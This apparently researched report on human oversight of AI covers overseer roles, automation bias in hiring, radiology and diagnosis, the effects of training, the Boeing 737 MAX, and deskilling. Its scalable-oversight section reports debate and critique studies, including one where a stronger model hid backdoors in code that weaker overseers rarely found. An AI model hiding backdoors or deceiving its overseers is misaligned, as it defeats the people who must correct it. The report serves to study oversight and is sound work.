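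None of this is visible in the ordinary records of a reliable system. To estimate a reviewer's hit rate to within ten percentage points, an organisation would need about 90 real mistakes. If the system makes one mistake per 1,000 outputs, the organisation would have to independently check about 90,000 outputs to find that many. Planting known errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands and Duolingo with fake alerts, takes far fewer cases. But it may overstate the hit rate if reviewers look harder because they suspect a test, or if the planted errors are easier to spot than the system's real ones.

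## Who does the overseeing

Overseers differ in when they act, where they sit in an organisation, what they know and what they stand to lose. For example, when a hospital buys new scanners, the developer of its AI tool may see a drop in accuracy too gradual to show up in one radiologist's cases, while the radiologist knows things about each patient that the developer does not.

### Before or after the decision

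Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, divides overseers by their part in the decision. First-degree overseers, such as a doctor who weighs an AI tool's diagnosis, help make the decision, so the outcome could have been different without them. Second-degree overseers can only correct a decision after it is made, as in an appeal or an audit.

Meta's content moderation has both first- and second-degree overseers. Software removes most of the posts that break the company's rules and passes a smaller number to human moderators, the first-degree overseers, who decide whether those posts stay up. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is second-degree. In 2022 it decided to restore a cartoon about the Colombian police that Facebook's partly automated system had removed. Board members check single posts, as moderators do, so Laux's division differs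 from the one between reviewers and auditors.

Developers are harder to classify as overseers. A developer who sets the probability of fraud at which a bank's system rejects a card payment influences every later rejection without seeing any of them. Laux would give developers oversight duties case by case, mainly when a system keeps changing after release and its users could not oversee it alone.

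Moderators and appeals officers may also differ in how prone they are to automation bias. Laux points to experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when they compared the algorithm's advice with their own judgment. A moderator makes that comparison, but an appeals officer may have to choose between the system and the moderator. An untrained appeals officer might therefore side with the system more readily. This is an inference from other settings, and Laux thinks each system needs its own tests.

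Laux assumes that overseers of both kinds will sometimes fail, because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and he wants institutions to plan for this. For first-degree overseers, he suggests experiments to show that they improve decisions, appeals that expose bad decisions, and liability for negligence, which doctors already face. Auditors also need protection from their clients' influence. Because a company that picks its own auditor can decide whether to rehire it, Laux proposes rotating auditors, although rotation gives them less chance to build up experience. He also wants several oversight bodies with similar technical skill, so that they can check each other.

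Laux also proposes having several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's bad motive to prevail. The draft of the EU's AI Act that he analysed required two people to confirm matches from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. He argues that a second person may guard against bad motives, but that pooling judgments to improve accuracy takes at least three people. He considers his proposals more certain to improve incentives than competence.

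### Layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers by its position in an organisation. Overseers in the real-time layer act on single outputs, and those in the systemic layer, such as developers, act on patterns across many cases. Officers in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might read patient reports and order the developer to retrain the model.

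The layers of oversight depend on each other. If a radiologist notices that the tool keeps mistaking a harmless calcification for a bleed, overriding it each time protects only that radiologist's patients. To protect other patients, the radiologist has to report the fault to someone who can have the model retrained or stop its use for patients with such calcifications. A hospital therefore needs a way to pass on reports, and someone with time to read them.

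Adding overseers can also weaken oversight. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers. When they wrote down the roles, they found a risk that neither overseer would take full responsibility, because each could assume the other had checked.

### What each overseer knows and can change

| Overseer | Knows best | Can change | What can pull them off course |
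|---|---|---|---|
| User of the tool | The case at hand and its circumstances | The output in front of them | Productivity targets, fear of blame for contradicting the tool |
| Domain expert | What a good answer looks like | Outputs, and the standard for judging them | Overconfidence, boredom when checking replaces doing |
| Oversight expert | How AI systems fail | Monitoring, alarm thresholds, whether to escalate | Pressure to keep a useful system running |
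| Developer | How the system works and what tests found | The system itself | Sales, release dates, reluctance to find fault with one's own work |
| Outside auditor | Standards, and how other systems compare | Little directly, but can publish findings or refuse approval | The hope of another commission |
| Person affected | Their own circumstances and the harm done | Only their own case, through a complaint | Interest in one result, little information about other cases |

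The radiologist in the hospital case is both the tool's user and a domain expert, someone skilled in the task the system performs. An oversight expert is trained to detect failures in AI systems. A radiologist who reads scans well may not know that the tool has drifted. A clinical safety officer who tracks how often the tool's findings change from month to month may notice the drift without being able to read a scan.

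Domain experts may not want to oversee AI. Faas and colleagues warn that the work can be monotonous and remote from the skills that drew people to their profession. Participants in their grading workshops wanted to contribute something meaningful and to talk with other overseers. Faas and colleagues treat these concerns as part of effectiveness because a bored expert may stop looking for errors, but they did not test this.

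The person affected has a strong motive to find errors that harm them. A rejected job applicant may appeal and explain that a two-year gap in their CV was parental leave, which the recruiter could not have known. An applicant whom the system wrongly favoured is unlikely to complain. Appeals therefore reveal mistaken rejections much more often than mistaken acceptances, and only among people who know they can appeal.

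Even overseers who know the case and the system have to decide what counts as a mistake. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a person overseeing a hiring system in the EU would have to apply non-discrimination law, which relies heavily on context, and would not be bound by the provider's statistical measure of fairness. An output could therefore pass the provider's test even though the overseer should reject it, and it may be impossible to know for certain whether the overseer was right.

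### Hiring and lending professionals

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals correct a system that discriminates. Most of the researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany did a task that represented job performance, adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a trust game that represented a loan. Each received 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.

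The researchers then trained two types of AI system to predict the results. The "generic" type used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" type left out gender and nationality, which lowered its accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%. The generic systems strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The fair systems could still have picked up some differences between men and women through income.

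Between June and August 2023, 1,411 professionals, half from personnel departments and half from banking, each made 12 choices between two applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

Along with the advice, participants could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told them that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and that the fair system would prevent this.

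Participants mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, participants chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one.

The advice nevertheless changed who got chosen. Participants without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic system, participants discriminated against women and Italians. Even such weak advice can have a visible effect because the 477 people who saw the generic system made about 5,700 choices. Over that many choices, a slight influence shows up if it nearly always favours men, even if no participant notices it.

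Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This fits the low rate of agreement, but the generic system still had enough influence to reverse the preference between men and women. Aversion limited both the harm from the discriminatory system and the benefit of the fair one. The researchers had worried that prejudiced participants might use a fair system's grades as a baseline for tilting their choices more precisely, but they found no sign of this. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices equally with either system or none.

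In interviews and small workshops afterwards, 13 of the participants said that they represented their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They thought they could judge an applicant's "soft" qualities better than AI, but complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions is relevant here because a conscientious, loyal recruiter can still fail to protect an applicant from a discriminatory recommendation that suits the company.

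In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre concludes that organisations should not rely on individual overseers alone. It recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This would move part of the oversight from the real-time layer to the systemic one, where a small but consistent bias towards one group is visible.

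### Biased advice in résumé screening

In another experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants saw a job description and five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate whom the researchers included to disguise the study's purpose.

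Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or its recommendations were unbiased. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants followed the system's preference, whichever group it favoured. When the bias was severe, they chose the system's preferred candidates about 90% of the time, which HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes as only slightly less biased than the recommendations. The reviewers therefore passed the minimum test of useful oversight by slightly reducing the system's bias, but their decisions were much more biased than they would have been without AI.

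Wilson and colleagues report that even participants who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant could be vulnerable to the bias in some circumstances.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain why people followed the advice much more often in one. The Joint Research Centre told participants which system might lead them to discriminate and paid them by results. Its applicants also differed in income, education and interview score, which gave participants their own reasons to prefer one. In the résumé experiment, people working without help chose each group equally often, which suggests that the qualified candidates were hard to separate. A recommendation can easily settle such a choice, and the reviewer may not feel they have given up their own judgment. No one has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

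### Radiologists and the limits of expertise

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether professional skill protects against bad advice on a task with right answers. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system but was written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The 11 least experienced radiologists had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

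| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still far less often than when the suggestion was correct.

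The system alone was right in 28 of the 40 test cases, or 70%. If the rates in the table apply to those cases, inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% correctly, moderately experienced ones about 64% and very experienced ones about 71%. Only the very experienced group would have done as well as someone who accepted every suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in use. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time might lose radiologists' trust within weeks.

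Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested radiologists with a commercial product and its real mistakes. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

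Without the software, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 ratings of these harmless spots. With it, they were certain in only 7. The moderately experienced group went from 18 to 14, which could be due to chance, and the very experienced group stayed at 19. Experience seems to have given complete protection here, unlike in the mammography study.

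The difference may lie in the task. Many of the false marks were loops or normal widenings in a vessel, which a specialist can recognise on sight, whereas a BI-RADS category is a matter of degree. With only three very experienced readers, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. It tested only false alarms, and many participants said they weren't worried about the software missing aneurysms because they trusted its makers to have tuned it for sensitivity, so they might have been less careful when it did miss one.

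The inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms without the software and all of them with it. They also called more healthy patients ill when using it, though this increase was not statistically significant. All three groups read faster with the software. Whether such a tool is useful to a beginner therefore depends on how common aneurysms are among the patients. In routine practice, where few patients have one, false alarms matter far more than in a study where most of the scans contained one.

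Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to order a follow-up for a finding the software had marked, even if they doubted it, because ignoring it could have legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. In these cases the expert knows the system is probably wrong but still has a reason to go along with it. More expertise would not help, but a hospital rule that protects radiologists who document their disagreement might.

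A simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, suggests that wrong AI advice can affect actions more than diagnoses. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents who had chosen the correct BI-RADS category changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Residents chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3%. An organisation that checked only the recorded categories would miss most of this effect.

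Warnings do not always help. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

### Overseers who know less than the system

The radiologists could have read the scans without AI, but sometimes an AI system produces work that nobody available could have produced or could fully check. One response is to give the overseer an AI assistant, on the theory that confirming a mistake is easier than finding it. Someone who would miss a flaw in a 5,000-line program may recognise it when an assistant points to the line.

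In a critique, a model lists the faults it sees in an output and the overseer judges whether they are real. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 50 wrong. A critic finds a fault in 45 of the wrong answers but also invents a fault in 95 of the 950 right ones. If the overseer accepts every critique and reverses those answers, 100 answers will be wrong, twice as many as before. If the overseer instead upholds 80% of the genuine critiques and 10% of the invented ones, an average of 23.5 errors will remain. The critic does the searching, but the benefit still depends on whether the overseer can tell real faults from invented ones.

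In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two models argue for different answers before an overseer, and each tries to expose weaknesses in the other's case. Ideally, the dispute narrows to one small claim that a layperson can check, such as whether a passage contains a certain sentence. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending it.

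Results from 2024 were encouraging in some settings. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI found that models caught more deliberately inserted programming errors than paid human reviewers did, but also reported errors that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many real errors as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they had not read. People answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate between models that had read the story, compared with 60% without help.

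The debaters in that experiment could quote the story, and the software marked genuine quotations. Debate seems to help less without such an advantage. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had information they lacked, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

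In 2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, tested debate on subjects where the judges already held strong opinions. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues, also from 2025, estimated how oversight would fare as the gap in ability grew. It used models as overseers in four games and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, which would let the stronger chess player expect about 91% of the points, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate but only about 10% of the time when it had to find a backdoor that the stronger model had hidden in code. The games are simplified, but they suggest that help from debate may not carry over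 to the cases where deception matters most.

By 2026, people were using AI assistants in real oversight, including METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and the code reviews that He and colleagues studied. Neither case shows how many errors a person would have caught without the assistant.

The help can fail in several ways. Two copies of one model may share a weakness, so neither raises the decisive objection. An argument may be so long that no single step looks wrong, even though the conclusion is false. The judge may favour the more persuasive side even if it is wrong. An overseer who follows a critic as closely as the inexperienced radiologists followed their suggestions only replaces one system's errors with another's. Laux would require organisations to disclose when overseers rely on AI, along with that AI's methods and data, so that outsiders can look for these problems.

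Another possibility is to limit what the less capable party can override. Laux describes how Airbus chose "hard" automation, in which the flight system can overrule a pilot to prevent human error, while Boeing chose "soft" automation, which leaves the final decision to the pilot. Hard automation is difficult to reconcile with the draft AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to override a system. One amendment to the draft would have told overseers not to interfere where doing so increases the risk, but an overseer who knows less than the system is poorly placed to judge when interfering would do so.

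## What training does for overseers

Some overseers fail because they cannot tell good outputs from bad ones or don't know how to step in. Training can help with both problems, but it can mean very different things. For the radiologist whose tool looks for bleeding in head scans, it could take five forms.

| Training | Example | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in the task | Reading many scans under an expert's correction | Sensitivity (d′), because the radiologist can form an independent view |
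| AI literacy | A general course on what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to use them | Readiness to reject |
| Knowledge of one system's limits | A briefing on the tool's habit of mistaking calcifications for bleeds | Readiness to reject, higher for some cases and lower for others |
| Practice on the system's errors, with feedback | Judging stored findings, then learning which were wrong | Sensitivity, and a readiness to reject that suits the system |
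| Drills in stopping or replacing the system | Switching the tool off and reading a night's scans without it | Ability to intervene |

AI literacy courses teach people that AI systems make mistakes, which gives them a reason to reject more outputs, both right and wrong. This can increase the total number of errors. Suppose a course makes the original reviewer in the worked example more suspicious, lowering the criterion c from 0.70 to 0.20 while d′ stays at 1.90. The reviewer now rejects 77% of wrong outputs instead of 60%, but also 12.5% of right ones instead of 5%. If the system errs in 5% of 1,000 cases, about 130 errors remain after review, compared with 67.5 before the course and 50 without any review. The added suspicion would reduce errors only if the system were wrong in more than about 30% of cases.

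Overseers who know a particular system's limits avoid this problem because they can focus their suspicion on cases where errors are common. A radiologist who knows about the calcifications can examine those findings closely and accept most others.

The limits that matter depend on the overseer's role. In a hiring example from Gaube and colleagues, the manager who handles individual applicants learns to judge applicants and to use the system as decision support. The technician who monitors the whole system learns to assess technical benchmarks, and the compliance officer learns about fairness problems.

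Skill in the task also affects how people respond to bad advice. Among the 20 residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the more advanced had about one-tenth the odds of automation bias of the less advanced. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a decision aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Those who had completed their professional training used the advice differently from trainees. The groups compared in both studies also differ in age and career, so the comparisons cannot show how much of the difference comes from training.

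Being good at a task does not teach people how to oversee an AI system that does it. In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, most participants began by marking the exams by hand and comparing their grades with the AI system's, as if their job were grading.

### Three trials in Lahore

Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran three randomised trials with doctors in Pakistan who had all received training in AI. The doctors diagnosed up to six written cases, and graders scored their reasoning.

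| Doctors | Earlier training | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, of whom 58 finished | AI, including language models | Access to a language model | 71.4% with the model, 42.6% without |
| 44 | 20 hours of AI literacy | Errors in the advice for three of six cases | 84.9% with correct advice, 73.3% with errors |
| 72 | At least 10 hours on language models | Warning signals, with errors in the advice for three of six cases | 7.6 points higher with the signals |

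*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. All the doctors could use conventional resources, and the researchers randomly gave some of them a language model as well. The scores covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. After statistical adjustment, doctors with the model scored 27.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

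Even with training, doctors who used the model scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, so they failed the minimum test of useful oversight.

The Pakistani doctors' large gain may not be due to training. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found almost no gain in an earlier trial with 50 American physicians, but the two trials differ mainly in how well doctors did unaided. The Pakistani doctors scored slightly below the Americans with a model but far below them without one, so they had far more to gain. The trials also used different graders and took place in different health systems, and these differences alone could account for the gap between their results.

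The trial of flawed advice, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, addresses oversight more directly. Its 44 participants were doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They received diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which version each doctor had received.

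Doctors given flawed advice scored 14.0 points lower after adjustment (8.3 to 19.7) than doctors given correct advice. Their top choice was the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages understate the effect of an error because half of the advice given to the flawed-advice group was correct. If both groups did equally well on the cases with correct advice, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 62% on the remaining cases and made the right diagnosis their top choice in about 62% of them.

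NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The advice could not have misled the rest, so its effect on those who consulted it must have been larger than the average across all participants.

The third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy for automation bias. It gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Every doctor had to have at least ten hours of instruction and hands-on practice with a language model, according to the trial registration on ClinicalTrialsFinder. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set realistic expectations, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light.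 The rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families.

Doctors who saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). The researchers did not test the two signals separately, but the traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure cannot show which recommendation is wrong. The traffic light's value outside the trial depends on whether the other models make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may detect an inserted error more easily than one that language models tend to make.

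### How to measure the effect of a course

The three trials randomised access, errors and signals, but not training, because every participant had already taken a course. Doctors who received flawed advice lost 14 points, and without the course they might have lost 30 or the same 14. The trial shows only that 20 hours of instruction does not fully protect doctors from bad advice.

To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to take it and others to wait, then give correct advice to half of each group and flawed advice to the other half. The effect on oversight is the loss from flawed advice among untrained doctors minus the loss among trained ones. If 44 untrained doctors joined the 44 trained ones and their results varied as much, the margin of error on this difference would be about 8 points, so a cut in the loss from 14 points to 7 could easily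 go undetected. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that cut would need roughly 240 doctors.

Comparing the same people before and after a course does not necessarily isolate the effect of training. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026) tested 326 physicians from 39 countries before and after a 90-minute online course on using AI. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who passed rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. But the physicians could use ChatGPT only in the second test, so the results don't show whether they improved because of the course or because they could ask ChatGPT.

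Qunaibi and colleagues did not include an untrained group because they thought it impractical and feared that people would lose motivation without the course. They could have kept that incentive by giving everyone the course but letting half of the physicians use ChatGPT in the test before it. Only 326 of 1,665 eligible physicians completed the programme, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Afterwards, they were more confident in AI's accuracy. That helps a hospital that wants its staff to use the tool, but overseers who are more confident in a system may check it less.

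Experiments on general AI literacy have had comparison groups but have not measured whether people catch errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), the 141 people who played the part of a language model going through training rated their own AI literacy 3.8 points (about 0.6 standard deviations) higher than the 133 people in a control group did. A higher self-rating does not necessarily mean someone has become better at spotting wrong answers.

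*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) comes closer to testing the skill itself. Some students at one school attended a workshop on language models, and two days later the researchers tested, among other things, whether students noticed that a prompt lacked information the task required. Those who had attended handled the model better in a science task than those who had not. However, class timetables determined who attended, so the groups may already have differed in scientific ability, and a test after two days cannot show whether the effect lasts.

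Because of these gaps, organisations have no basis for deciding how much training is enough. In open-source intelligence, analysts gather and assess public information. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of this field, lists as an unanswered question how familiar with language models a person must be, at minimum, to oversee them. It recommends courses that measure proficiency and are developed alongside the systems the analysts will oversee.

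### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

The simplest form of training is a short instruction before the work begins. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared two things such an instruction might contain. Participants chose among job applicants using a dashboard that displayed an AI system's analysis. Some received general information about the system, others learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. The study combined each version with either highly summarised or more detailed data, which made six conditions.

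The researchers expected both warnings to make people examine the information systematically instead of relying on shortcuts. Participants warned about possible errors did check more and also rated the quality of their own decisions higher. Participants told about their responsibility did not check more.

This may be because a person who feels responsible but believes the system is accurate will see accepting its advice as the responsible choice. A warning about errors changes that belief. Organisations that want more careful reviewers should therefore not expect much from asking them to accept responsibility on a form.

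Participants who checked more also selected more suitable applicants. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may both check more and choose better. An increase in checking also doesn't guarantee fewer errors in a different task. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one even after a warning.

Kupfer and colleagues also found that people who saw highly summarised data spent less time on that part of the dashboard, and they recommend showing less summarised data. Warning reviewers that the system can be wrong does little to help them if they see only a final ranking.

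### Practice on a system's mistakes

Experiencing an automated aid's errors during training can affect overseers differently from being told that errors happen. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated industrial process with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, though participants in general still checked too little.

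*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) offers a theory of how such practice works. People start with a general idea of when to rely on the system. After a memorable example, they apply its lesson to similar cases and keep the general idea for everything else. For example, a radiologist who sees the tool mistake a calcification for a bleed would become wary of its readings of calcifications, but not of its readings of images blurred by movement. The trainer should therefore pick examples from each area where the person's general idea is wrong. In the proposed training, people make a prediction for each example and then learn how they and the system did.

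Ordinary work is a poor substitute for training on chosen examples. If a system errs in 5% of cases, fifty randomly selected outputs contain two or three errors on average, which is too few to cover several kinds of failure.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) compared this kind of practice with no training. An algorithm found groups of cases in which people should rely on the AI system more or less, and described them in plain language. On a task with road images, people and the system were each right about 79% of the time alone, but 77.2% of the time together without training. Practice based on the algorithm's groups raised the pairs' accuracy by 5.4%, making them more accurate than either people or the system alone. A simpler form of practice did not help significantly, so the gain probably came from learning the system's strengths and weaknesses,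 not just from getting used to the task.

The same method had no effect on exam-style knowledge questions. The system alone scored about 20 points higher than people alone. People working with the system scored about 75%, slightly more than the system alone, whether or not they had practiced. The researchers attribute the lack of effect to this wide gap and to the explanations that came with the system's answers. Someone who doesn't know the subject may learn where the system is weak but still not have a better answer.

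Practising on a set with many errors also makes errors seem more common than they are. If half of the practice cases are wrong, the best criterion for that set is a c of 0. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 who kept this criterion for 1,000 cases from a system with a 5% error rate would leave about 171 errors, more than three times as many as the system alone. Practice should therefore end with a realistic mix of cases, or at least with the true error rate.

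People also need feedback to learn from the job itself, and many oversight jobs provide little. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course, where an AI assistant helped 159 students with weekly exercises. Each tutor reviewed anonymous records of at least five conversations a week and gave feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings and held workshops after six and twelve weeks.

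The tutors were qualified to teach the course and had experience with AI tools, but they struggled with how repetitive the oversight was, how little contact it gave them with students or each other, and their inability to see whether their interventions had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback first, so the researchers used it to update the assistant only once. A tutor who had misjudged an answer would have been unlikely to find out.

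In the final weeks, the researchers added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more stimulating, and a sharing function that gave them a sense of community. The tutors were still unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for the missing link between an intervention and its result. The study had eight participants and did not count the errors they caught, so it cannot show whether their oversight got worse. It does show that experienced overseers can work for months without the feedback that practice requires.

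### Acting on a doubt

*EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents rate videos of teaching. To test whether people could check the system, the researchers planted errors among its ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but 29% of those off by two.

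Yet the experts rarely revised their own ratings. The researchers conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their decision. Oversight was moderately good when measured by what the experts thought (d′ of about 1.1), but much weaker when measured by what they changed. A course that made them better at spotting errors would have given them more doubts that they didn't act on.

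Drills address this step. Airline pilots already know what an engine failure is, but they rehearse one in a simulator until they respond quickly. A hospital could have its radiologists practice stopping the tool, reporting the fault and working through a queue of scans without it. Unlike a written procedure, a drill also shows whether the controls work and whether the staff can manage the load.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

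Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had neither the information nor the practice they needed to handle failures of MCAS, a flight control function that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not an AI system, but the pilots, like overseers of AI systems, had to notice when it went wrong and take over. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

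Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pilots of the previous 737 model could move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that Boeing had a financial reason to avoid simulator training, having promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required it. The committee also reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

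Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut the electric power to the motor that moved the tail surface, and they knew these switches from an older emergency procedure. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, that crew used the switches and landed safely. The next day's crew did not use them and kept trying to counter MCAS until they lost control.

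After that crash, Boeing and the regulator reminded pilots of the procedure. The Ethiopian crew followed part of it and flipped the switches, but they could not move the tail surface back by hand, probably because the aircraft's high speed put too much air pressure on it. They turned the power on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. This crew had information that the Lion Air crew lacked, but they had never rehearsed the failure, and the manual backup was much harder to use than pilots would expect from the instructions.

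The regulator required simulator training before the MAX could return to service. Boeing also redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. The redesign made it easier to rely on training, because pilots no longer had to counter a repeated fault within seconds.

### Losing skill through reliance

Working with AI can also undo training, because people who stop doing a task themselves may lose the skill they need to check the system or take over from it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations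 in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the tool. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it.

| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
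|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without the tool fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If using the tool caused the fall, then when they worked without it, these doctors missed about a fifth of the patients they would previously have identified.

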